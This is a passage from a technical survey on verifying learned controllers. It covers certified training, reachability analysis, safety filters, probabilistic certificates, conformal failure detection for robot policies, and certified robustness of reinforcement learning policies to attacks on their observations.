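A network can pass every search for counterexamples and still be very hard to verify, because the verifier's bounds are loose. Certified training uses those bounds as the training objective. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, define g(x) as the amount by which the Lyapunov conditions fail at x. Linear bound propagation gives an upper limit ḡ on g over a whole box of states, and training adjusts the policy and V to minimise

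max(0, ḡ).

When this value reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state in the box. Bounds over the full region would be too loose to use, so the program starts with tens of thousands of small boxes and splits those it cannot yet verify. After training, α,β-CROWN starts from these boxes and further splits the ones that are still difficult.

The table compares the results with the best earlier ones, which came from counterexample-guided training. The last column gives the volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the box of states considered.

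| System | State variables | Earlier: time, region volume | Certified training: time, region volume | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2.2 min, 0.037 | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Aircraft taking off vertically | 6 | none | 16 s, 47 | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1.0% |
| The same, with an estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

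The times cover only verification, and training took up to 2 hours, often longer than counterexample-guided training. On the last task, α,β-CROWN had to examine 2.7 billion boxes, and without the boxes from training it did not finish within 12 hours. The certified shares are small for the larger systems, although there may be no controller that can stabilise every state in the box.

This method also produced the 275-parameter drone network from VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues explain that in this case a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

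Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification in one procedure. They pass zonotopes through the barrier network and compute a loss that can be zero only if all the barrier conditions hold. When the loss reaches zero, training stops and the proof is complete. The method was tested on 13 benchmarks with 2 to 9 state variables. All ten runs on each benchmark succeeded, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. The method was faster than FOSSIL, a program that uses counterexamples, on nine of the benchmarks. On one of the others, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. These benchmarks have fixed equations and no learned controller, so they are easier than the closed loops in the table.

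### Larger systems

Verification still gets much harder with each added state variable. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained policies and Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems of increasing size and used weaker checks as the systems grew:

- With two state variables, α,β-CROWN proved the conditions in about 4 seconds, whereas dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.
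- For a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.
- With six state variables, a search for counterexamples found none, but there was no proof of convergence.
- For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches could still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

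For one of the six-variable systems, a quadrotor moving in a plane, they obtained a weaker guarantee. They proved that V always decreases within a thin band around a smaller region, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. No trajectory can therefore cross the band and leave the region, but the proof does not show that those inside converge. Even this weaker proof took 58 hours. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge, even with graphics processors.

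Special structure can remove this obstacle. Alavi and colleagues consider monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. For example, adding cars to one stretch of road now never leaves fewer cars on any stretch later. If the barrier function is monotone too, the highest corner of a box of states gives the worst case for the whole box. The one-dimensional closed loop is monotone, so checking that the single state x = 2 stays at 2 proves that no state below 2 can ever rise above it.

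Using this property, Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 13 minutes with 13,666 simulator runs. They needed to know that the system is monotone, but they did not need its equations. The method also requires that raising a variable never takes the system out of the unsafe set, as when "unsafe" means "too many cars". The number of simulator runs stays small only if the number of boxes does not grow with the number of variables. A robot with a learned policy rarely has this structure, so the result does not show that verifiers can handle robots with thousands of state variables.

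### A quadruped doing handstands

In Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), *ContractionPPO*, the aim is a contraction certificate for a four-legged robot. The method trains a policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and, alongside it, a second network that computes a metric M(x). Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop's motion with respect to its state, and let Ṁ be the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. The closed loop contracts if

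AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + αM ⪯ 0

at every state. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that multiplying the matrix by any displacement δ on both sides never gives a positive number. The squared distance between neighbouring trajectories then shrinks at a rate of at least α.

Training penalises violations of a related condition at states that the simulated robot visits. This encourages contraction but does not prove it for the states in between, and Zinage and colleagues did not run a verifier on them. They rely instead on a theorem that the closed loop contracts if bounds on how quickly the plant, the policy and the metric can change add up to less than α. The theorem covers only the states explored in training and assumes that trajectories never leave them. Zinage and colleagues report no values of these bounds for their robot, so they do not show that their sum is less than α.

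The theorem also has a sign error. The term with α is positive in the contraction condition and in the first part of the proof, but negative in the final bound. For a plant that never moves, all the bounds on change are zero, so the result is −α and the theorem implies contraction, even though two different states stay equally far apart forever. With the sign corrected, the total adds α to numbers that are zero or more, so it can never be negative and the theorem would never apply.

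*ContractionPPO* thus offers test results for the quadruped but no formal guarantee. The robot had to stay within a circle of radius 0.8 metres while doing a handstand on a moving platform. It succeeded, but robots using ordinary PPO and two other methods drifted out. It also stayed inside in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not met in training. A table reports no failures in 2,500 episodes, but the text gives an average failure rate of 10%. For ordinary PPO, the table gives 99% and the text 89%. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, which may well come from the contraction penalty, but they do not bound what the robot will do in other conditions.

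### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A certificate may cover only part of the safe region. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Manganaris and colleagues list among the main approaches to safe learned control, aims to compute all of it. It starts from a margin ℓ(x) that is negative exactly at the unsafe states. In the one-dimensional example, ℓ(x) = 5 − |x|. The value function Φ(x, t) is the smallest margin reached between time t and the horizon T, starting from x, when the controller maximizes that minimum and the disturbance minimizes it. The states with Φ(x, 0) ≥ 0 are exactly those from which some controller can keep the system safe until T.

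For a plant ẋ = f(x, u, w), with action u and disturbance w, the value function satisfies

min{ ℓ(x) − Φ(x, t), ∂Φ/∂t + max_u min_w ∇Φ·f(x, u, w) } = 0,

with Φ(x, T) = ℓ(x). The equation covers two possibilities. If the smallest margin occurs right now, then Φ = ℓ. If it occurs later, Φ stays constant along the trajectory while both sides act optimally. To analyse a fixed policy, one drops the maximum over u and inserts the policy's action.

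In discrete time, one can compute the value function by working backwards from the horizon. With Φ₀ = ℓ,

Φₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w Φₖ(next state) }.

In the one-dimensional example with actions between −0.4 and 0.4, this gives Φₖ(x) = 3 − 1.2ᵏ(|x| − 2) for |x| > 2. This value becomes negative after enough steps, however close |x| starts to 2. The example policy already pushes with full force whenever |x| > 1, so no controller with the same action limit has a larger safe region than [−2, 2].

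The standard numerical method stores Φ on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 values, one with six needs a trillion, and a full quadrotor model, which has twelve, needs 10²⁴.

A neural network can represent Φ without a grid. Training minimizes the difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states, but a small average error does not rule out a large error at some state. With an unlimited horizon, the true value in the one-dimensional example drops from 3 to minus infinity at |x| = 2. A continuous network can only approximate this drop. If its output crosses zero at 2.05, it labels the state 2.03 as safe, although the trajectory starting there breaks the limit at step 26.

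One way to regain soundness is to bound the error. If each backward step adds an error of at most ε at every state, the total error after k steps is at most kε, because taking minima and maxima never enlarges errors. States whose computed value is at least kε are then certainly safe for k steps. Another way is to treat the learned function as a candidate barrier and verify it. Raising the required value from zero might shrink the region to |x| ≤ 1.95, which passes the check because the state 1.95 moves to 1.94. Such a proof does not depend on how accurately the network solved the equation.

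Li and colleagues (2025) used this second approach with Zubov's equation, a related equation whose exact solution W is below 1 everywhere in the region of attraction and nowhere else. For the cart balancing a pole, networks from the first stage of training, in which they learn to approximate W, passed every trajectory test, but every attempt to verify them formally failed. After further training on counterexamples, α,β-CROWN could verify the networks from all five runs.

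### Safety filters and shields

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and replaces actions that could lead to danger. The proof then covers only the filter and the plant, so it holds even if the policy is too large to verify or is badly wrong.

The filter must keep the state in a region from which safety remains possible, which is [−2, 2] in the one-dimensional example. Blocking only actions that make the next state unsafe is not enough. At x = 4.5, an action of −0.4 leads to exactly 5, which is still allowed, but from there even a full push back leads to 5.6. At x = 1.9, the next state is 2.28 + u, so the filter requires u ≤ −0.28. It replaces a proposed action of −0.1 with −0.28 but leaves −0.35 unchanged. At x = 2.5, returning to the region in one step would require an action of −1 or lower, which the motor cannot produce.

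Continuous-time filters often use a control barrier function h, which is at least zero in the safe region. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

This lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The filter works only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the inequality. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to verify this. The left side is linear in u, so its maximum is at a corner of the set of allowed actions, and α,β-CROWN only has to check that the best corner at each state in the region satisfies the inequality.

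Shields apply the same idea to plants with finitely many states and actions. A program works out in advance which actions allow the plant to stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks the others. For a delivery robot whose battery must never run out, the shield would block any move that leaves the charger out of range, even if the battery would last another hour.

Both methods need a model of the plant and its current state while the system is running. They guarantee only what the filter enforces, and a policy that the filter often overrides may perform poorly. Whenever the filter overrides the policy, a saliency map of the policy explains an action that the plant did not receive.

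## What can be guaranteed when the system is random or can only be sampled?

The certificates described so far must hold for every disturbance the model allows, however unlikely. Where that requirement is too strict, engineers can instead try to bound the probability of failure in one of two very different ways.

If analysts have a model that gives the probability of each disturbance, they can prove a statement such as "the robot reaches its goal safely with probability at least 99%". The proof is certain, and chance enters only through the disturbances. If they can only run the system and observe it, they get a statistical bound, such as "the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence". This bound can be false if the runs happen to be an unrepresentative sample, and the confidence level limits how often that happens.

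### Certificates that fall on average

For a known random model, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V of the state that proves that the closed loop reaches the goal set, without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. It has to satisfy four conditions:

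- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stops playing if she reaches $4. If she reached $4 more than a quarter of the time, she would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less, so the probability that it reaches 1/(1 − p), and therefore that the state becomes unsafe, is at most 1 − p. The state also cannot avoid both the goal and the unsafe set forever, because V decreases by at least ε per step on average and never drops below zero. The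 state therefore reaches the goal with probability at least p. The method cannot prove p = 1 if there is an unsafe set, because V would have to be infinite there.

A random version of the one-dimensional example adds 0.3 or −0.3 to the state at each step, with equal probability. The starting set is |x| ≤ 0.9, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.6, and V(x) = x²/0.81. From x = 1.5 the next state is 1.1 or 1.7, so x² falls from 2.25 to 2.05 on average. V falls by at least 0.048 on average at every state where |x| is between 0.6 and 1.8. V equals 4 at |x| = 1.8 and is higher at the unsafe states, so 1/(1 − p) can be 4, which proves a success probability of at least 75%. The true chance of failure is under 1%, so the bound is correct but loose.

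### How high a probability can be proved?

Researchers usually train V as a neural network and check the last condition on a grid of states. They extend the result to the states in between with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The check gets harder as p rises, because V must be steeper and a steeper function needs a finer grid. For p = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones.

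Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. On four tasks with two state variables, they proved guarantees of 99.9999% in under three minutes on average. Without these two changes, they could prove only 80% for a pendulum using the same program, and it took 12 minutes. With three state variables, they reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. On a task with four, they proved up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but for only 5 of 10 random seeds.

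A long task can be split into parts that are proved separately. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tested this on a robot that must cross a nine-room floor from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs its motion. A single policy for the whole trip sometimes hit walls, and the original method could not prove anything about it. Their program trained a separate policy and certificate for each of several shorter trips between rooms. It found a route of three trips with proved success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guaranteed success probability of at least 33.0% for the whole task.

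That figure is low for a safety guarantee, and probably far below the true success rate, since none of the plotted trajectories of the combined policy touched a wall. Multiplying bounds compounds the slack in each one, so Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound. If V shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 per step, and the state needs at least N steps to become unsafe, the chance of failure is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ, where λ is the lowest value of V on the unsafe set. With typical values from the nine rooms and λ = 100, the guarantee rises from 99% to 99.87%.

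Certified training on a verifier's bounds also works for random systems. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, applied it to a state space divided into cells. They proved success probabilities of 95% for continuous-time random systems with up to five state variables, whereas an earlier method ran out of memory at three. The five-variable proof used 342,000 cells and took almost 32 hours. They also trained a policy and its certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight. That system has three state variables, and the training took about 23 hours.

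Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) consider rewards that a policy earns only once it has done what the specification requires. If the task is to reach a goal and stay there, the policy earns 1 for each step spent at the goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ < 1, so the expected return rises on average as the goal gets closer. Subtracting the return from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average, as a certificate must. The theorem assumes that the policy succeeds with probability 1 and that its expected time to the goal is bounded. Abate and colleagues computed the return exactly on a small grid world. A trained network only estimates the return, so someone would still have to verify that the resulting function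 meets the conditions for a certificate.

### Watching a certificate after deployment

All these proofs depend on the assumed probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests during operation whether V still falls on average. V can rise by chance, so a single rise doesn't prove that it has stopped falling on average. The monitor therefore places imaginary bets that V will fall less than it should.

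One of their examples is a robot on a hill that, according to the model, slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step scores −¼, so the average score is zero if the model is right. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money, stakes a fraction s of it at each step, and multiplies its money by 1 + s × score. As long as the model is right, no betting strategy makes money on average. The gambler's inequality above then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 units keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the deployment lasts.

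There is no such general guarantee that a monitor will detect a problem, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. When a building's heating lost 8% of its effect, a monitor that based its bets on what had happened in similar states detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while one that weighted all past observations equally never detected it. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller by 5%, each of their three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run.

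### Counting runs without a failure

Without a model of the disturbances, the simplest guarantee comes from counting. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction q of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the failure rate q is 1% or more, the chance of 299 successes in a row is at most 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. So 299 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%. If one run fails, the same conclusion requires 473 runs in total.

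The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that this particular policy is good enough. A policy that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tests 20 such policies, on average one passes, so quoting the bound for the policy that passed would be misleading.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the starting states were drawn from. In the original one-dimensional example, which has no disturbances, starts drawn uniformly from [−2.5, 2.5] fail 20% of the time over a long horizon, because every start beyond ±2 eventually breaks the limit. Starts drawn from [−2, 2] never fail, so no number of runs from that interval would reveal that a start at 2.3 always fails.

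The length of the runs matters just as much. From [−2.5, 2.5], no run fails within 9 steps, so a tester who stopped there would never see a failure, but 0.6% fail within 10 steps and 17% within 20. As Žikelić and colleagues point out, sampling usually cannot establish a reach-avoid property over an unlimited horizon, because no finite run shows that a system will never reach its goal.

### Conformal prediction

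Counting failures ignores how close the successful runs came to failing. Conformal prediction uses a score for each trajectory, such as the largest |x| it reached. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure. Run K calibration trajectories, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and let C be the score in position

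⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new trajectory is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. With K = 99 and δ = 5%, C is the 95th lowest score. At least 19 calibration trajectories are necessary for δ = 5%, since with fewer the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list.

The proof requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. The proof does not depend on the network, the plant or the shape of the distribution.

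For 10-step runs of the one-dimensional example starting in [−2.5, 2.5], C is typically around 4.3. A new run therefore stays below about 4.3 with probability 95%, which is more informative than knowing that it probably stays below 5. However, the 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. An unlucky calibration set of 99 runs could give a C that 10% of new runs exceed.

### The scenario approach

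The scenario approach uses samples to design something as well as to test it. An engineer draws N random cases, requires the design to meet its constraints in all of them, and picks the best design that does. The plain zero-failure formula no longer applies, because the engineer chose the design to fit the samples. For convex problems, a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. With confidence 1 − δ, the design then violates its constraints in at most a fraction ε of cases. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

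Kong and colleagues use this for certificates that are too large for their cell-by-cell method. They train the certificate network, then freeze all but its last layer, which turns the remaining problem into a linear program. With a million states sampled from a system with ten state variables, the calculation took 94 seconds. The certificate conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

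That does not bound failures at 0.013%, because the samples are single states, while a trajectory passes through many and may enter the small region where the conditions fail. In the one-dimensional example, suppose someone proposes |x| ≤ 2.001 as a region that the state never leaves. Only 0.008% of the states in it leave in one step, but 0.05% leave eventually, six times as many. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the success probability holds only if the conditions are also true in the unchecked region.

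### Rare failures, new conditions and opponents

Ruling out a failure rate of p requires roughly 3/p runs without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million runs. If each run lasts a minute, the test takes almost six years of continuous operation, and it has to start again whenever the policy changes.

Rare-event methods reduce this by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate. Suppose starting states in the one-dimensional example follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About 1 run in 16,000 starts beyond ±2 and eventually fails. If the test instead draws starts with a standard deviation of 2, almost a third of runs fail. To recover the original failure rate, importance sampling weights each failure by how likely its start was under the original distribution relative to the new one. A failure that starts just beyond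 2 counts as about 0.002 of a failure. The method works well here because we already know where the failures are. If the new distribution rarely produces some unknown kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

Statistical bounds also fail when conditions change, because new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. An opponent can cause a more extreme change. An opponent who can choose the starting state will pick 2.3 every time, however rarely it occurs in normal use, and one who can tamper with the policy's observations has further options. To cover such an opponent, a guarantee must hold for every case the opponent can choose.

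### Sampling large robot policies

The best argument for sampling is that it works on policies that no verifier can handle. The 299 runs are enough whether a network has two neurons or billions, whereas the networks in the closed-loop competition described earlier have at most about a thousand. Lindemann and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for this reason. For the largest robot policies, a statistical guarantee is often the only realistic kind.

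Vision-language-action models are policies of this kind. They take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot arm movements. Recent work uses conformal prediction to detect during a run that such a policy is about to fail. In *SAFE* (2025), a small network maps the policy's internal activations to a risk score at each step. The alarm threshold is the average score of successful calibration runs at that step plus a margin, which conformal prediction sets so that few successful runs ever cross the threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a similar time-varying threshold to find when a failure begins, and applies it to the policies π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA.

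*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves a bound on the probability that a successful run triggers an alarm, provided that the run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The bound covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Experiments are needed to measure how many failures a detector catches.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests failure detection under new conditions, including clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. Its version of the detector adds runs with deliberate changes of this kind to the training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures that were caught.

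| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every column. But for π0 on the real robot, both detectors scored lower than predicting failure every time. That strategy scores well on F1 when most runs fail, though it would be useless in practice. The detectors' low scores still show how much a calibrated detector's performance can drop when conditions change. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not claim that the altered runs are exchangeable with those in deployment, so the conformal guarantee does not carry over to the new conditions.

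## What if the observations are wrong or attacked?

Most of the proofs above assume that the policy receives the true state. Real policies act on sensor readings, which can be wrong by accident or through tampering. In the usual model of both cases, the true state is x(t), but the policy receives x(t) + e(t), where each entry of the error e(t) lies between −δ and δ. The policy returns the action π(x(t) + e(t)), which is then applied to the plant in its true state x(t). An adversary may choose a new error at every step, knowing the policy and everything that has happened so far. A guarantee against the worst such adversary also covers any sensor whose errors stay within δ.

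A step-wise proof shows that no allowed observation error changes an action, or changes it by much. A multi-step proof bounds safety or total reward over the whole run. At x = 2.5 in the one-dimensional example, no error smaller than 1.5 changes the action, yet the trajectory still breaks the limit. Near 0, even a tiny error changes the action, but the state can remain safe.

### The one-dimensional example under attack

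The policy's output changes at most 0.4 times as fast as its input, so a shift of up to δ changes the action by at most 0.4δ. That fact alone does not prove safety. At x = 2 a full push of −0.4 exactly cancels the plant's growth, so any weaker push would let the state leave the region [−2, 2]. But if δ is at most 1, the observation at x = 2 is still at least 1, and the policy still pushes with full force. For any x between 0 and 2, the most harmful shift makes the policy see x − 1, and the next state is

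1.2x − 0.4(x − 1) = 0.8x + 0.4,

which is at most 2. The opposite shift cannot take the state below −0.4, and negative states behave symmetrically. No sequence of shifts of up to 1 can therefore move the state out of [−2, 2]. The attack still has an effect, because a constant shift of −δ drives the state towards 2δ instead of 0.

With δ = 1.2, an attacker who always subtracts 1.2 from the observation can drive the state out of the region:

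| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 1.74 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| Observed state | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.78 | |
| Action | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.31 | |

Even if the attacker stops after step 9 and all later observations are perfect, the state moves away from 2 and breaks the limit |x| ≤ 5 at step 31. Over unlimited time, every start in [−2, 2] is safe for any δ up to 1, but no start is safe for any larger δ.

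### Certifying single actions

A network verifier can prove that no observation within δ of the true one changes the chosen action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this to Atari agents, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. For agents trained to resist such changes, the verifier certified every action in Pong, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

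If a verifier certifies every action in a recorded run, and the game has no randomness, an attacker cannot change that run or its reward. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one uncertified action can make the guarantee on total reward useless or impractical to compute. If the verifier certifies 98.4% of actions, a run of 1,000 decisions has about 16 points where an attacker might steer the game into states that the recorded run never visited.

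An earlier method by Lütjens and colleagues picks the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over the possible states. Kumar and colleagues object that this method bounds only the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

### Training against an adversary

Zhang and colleagues also gave the problem its standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state. The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may present when the true state is s. For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's.

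Finding the best policy is harder. In one three-state example, the adversary can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy has an expected return of 100 without attacks and 0 with them, while a policy that picks actions at random gets 50 either way. In some of these problems, no policy is best in every state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst adversary lowers the expected return by at most

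2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where γ is the discount factor and R the largest possible reward in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at an allowed observation, meaning the most by which the probability of any set of actions can differ. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5%. Its practical use was to motivate a training penalty on the largest change in the policy's output that an allowed error can cause.

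The penalty helped against the attacks of the time, but attacks then improved. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) alternated between training an attacker by reinforcement learning and training the policy. The choice of attack greatly affects the measured return. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), an ordinary policy had an average return of 3,081 without attacks and 2,923 with random errors. An attack that maximised the change in each action lowered its return to 1,763, and a learned attacker lowered it to 79.

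*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that a penalty alone did not improve performance against strong attacks. Training against a very strong attacker can also fail, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because the effects of the attacks build up along the trajectory until the task becomes impossible and the policy has nothing to learn from.

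*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) estimates a policy's return under attack without training an attacker. The method uses bounds on the network's output to approximate how probable each recorded action would have been under the worst observation errors. It divides this probability by the action's original probability, then weights each recorded run by the product of these ratios over its steps. The product can vanish or explode over long runs, so the method uses short stretches of each run. On simulated robots, policies trained on this estimate had better worst-case performance than those trained with earlier methods.

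Andam and colleagues also found that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one policy often do little to another, so a policy in other studies can look robust because nobody tuned the attacker for it. They trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. In a broader comparison, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust training methods under 273 settings that included errors in observations, actions and plants. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. None of these tests guarantees robustness, because a stronger attacker may exist.

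### Adding noise to the observations

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee for the whole run, and it needs no model of the plant. Kumar and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. The attacker has a total budget B, which means that the squares of all the errors, over every input and every step, add up to at most B². Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it. Success can be any event, such as winning a game or earning more than 100 points. Under attack, the policy still succeeds with probability at least

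N(N⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 99%, the guarantee is 91% for B = σ, 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ.

If an error or attack is small compared with the noise level σ, the noisy observations look much the same with and without it, so outcomes that were common before must remain fairly common. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound for an attacker who spends the whole budget on one input at the first step also holds for every attacker who adapts to the noise. Applying this bound to many reward thresholds gives a lower bound on the expected total reward. They estimated the probabilities from 10,000 runs, so the result holds with 95% confidence.

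The budget B covers the whole run, so longer runs need a larger budget, which weakens the guarantee. Allowing an error of up to δ on each of d inputs for T steps requires B = δ√(dT). With δ = 0.05, four inputs and 100 steps, B is 1. If σ is 0.2, that is 5σ, and a success rate of 99% gives a guarantee of only 0.4%. Kumar and colleagues got useful bounds for a single round of Pong but report that the certificates do not scale to a full game.

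This bound cannot be improved without assumptions about the environment, because there is a case that attains it. But a particular plant may correct errors that the bound counts as permanent damage. The argument for δ = 1 in the one-dimensional example uses the plant's equation and covers runs of any length, even though the total size of the errors can grow without limit.

Recent work has raised the certified values without removing this limitation. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the policy so that each decision tolerates larger errors. This doubled the certified return in a version of CartPole where the policy sees five frames, at one noise level and for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains were smaller in Atari games, and training took about twice as long on most tasks.

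Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that also penalises variable returns:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)], with β < 0.

For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Training with moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified values in CartPole and Lunar Lander, especially for large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them. A possible explanation comes from a machine-maintenance problem, where a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious one wastes money on repairs. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem about adaptive attackers suggests that this restriction loses no generality when the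 noise is Gaussian, but Li, Panda and Xiang treat it as an assumption.

### Hamilton–Jacobi analysis with observation errors

If the plant's equations are known, reachability analysis can include observation errors directly. A forward method bounds the policy's output over every observation that the current set of states could produce. This set is larger than the set of states, so the bounds are looser, and the looseness accumulates from step to step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) works backwards from the unsafe set instead.

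Ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi analysis lets the controller choose the best action for the true state, which a policy with wrong observations cannot do. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the policy and treat the observation error as a second disturbance. With the margin ℓ and the value function Φ from earlier, the equation becomes

min{ ℓ(x) − Φ(x, t), ∂Φ/∂t + min_{e,w} ∇Φ·f(x, π(x + e), w) } = 0,

where w is the disturbance on the plant and e the observation error. A state with Φ(x, 0) > 0 is safe whatever the errors do within their bounds, even if they change at every instant.

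The minimum over e is difficult to compute because the expression being minimized includes the policy. If the policy is a simple formula or a table, one can compute the minimum exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the actions the network could return at each state from any possible observation, and take the minimum over the actions within those bounds. This can only lower Φ, so it may label safe states unsafe but not the reverse.

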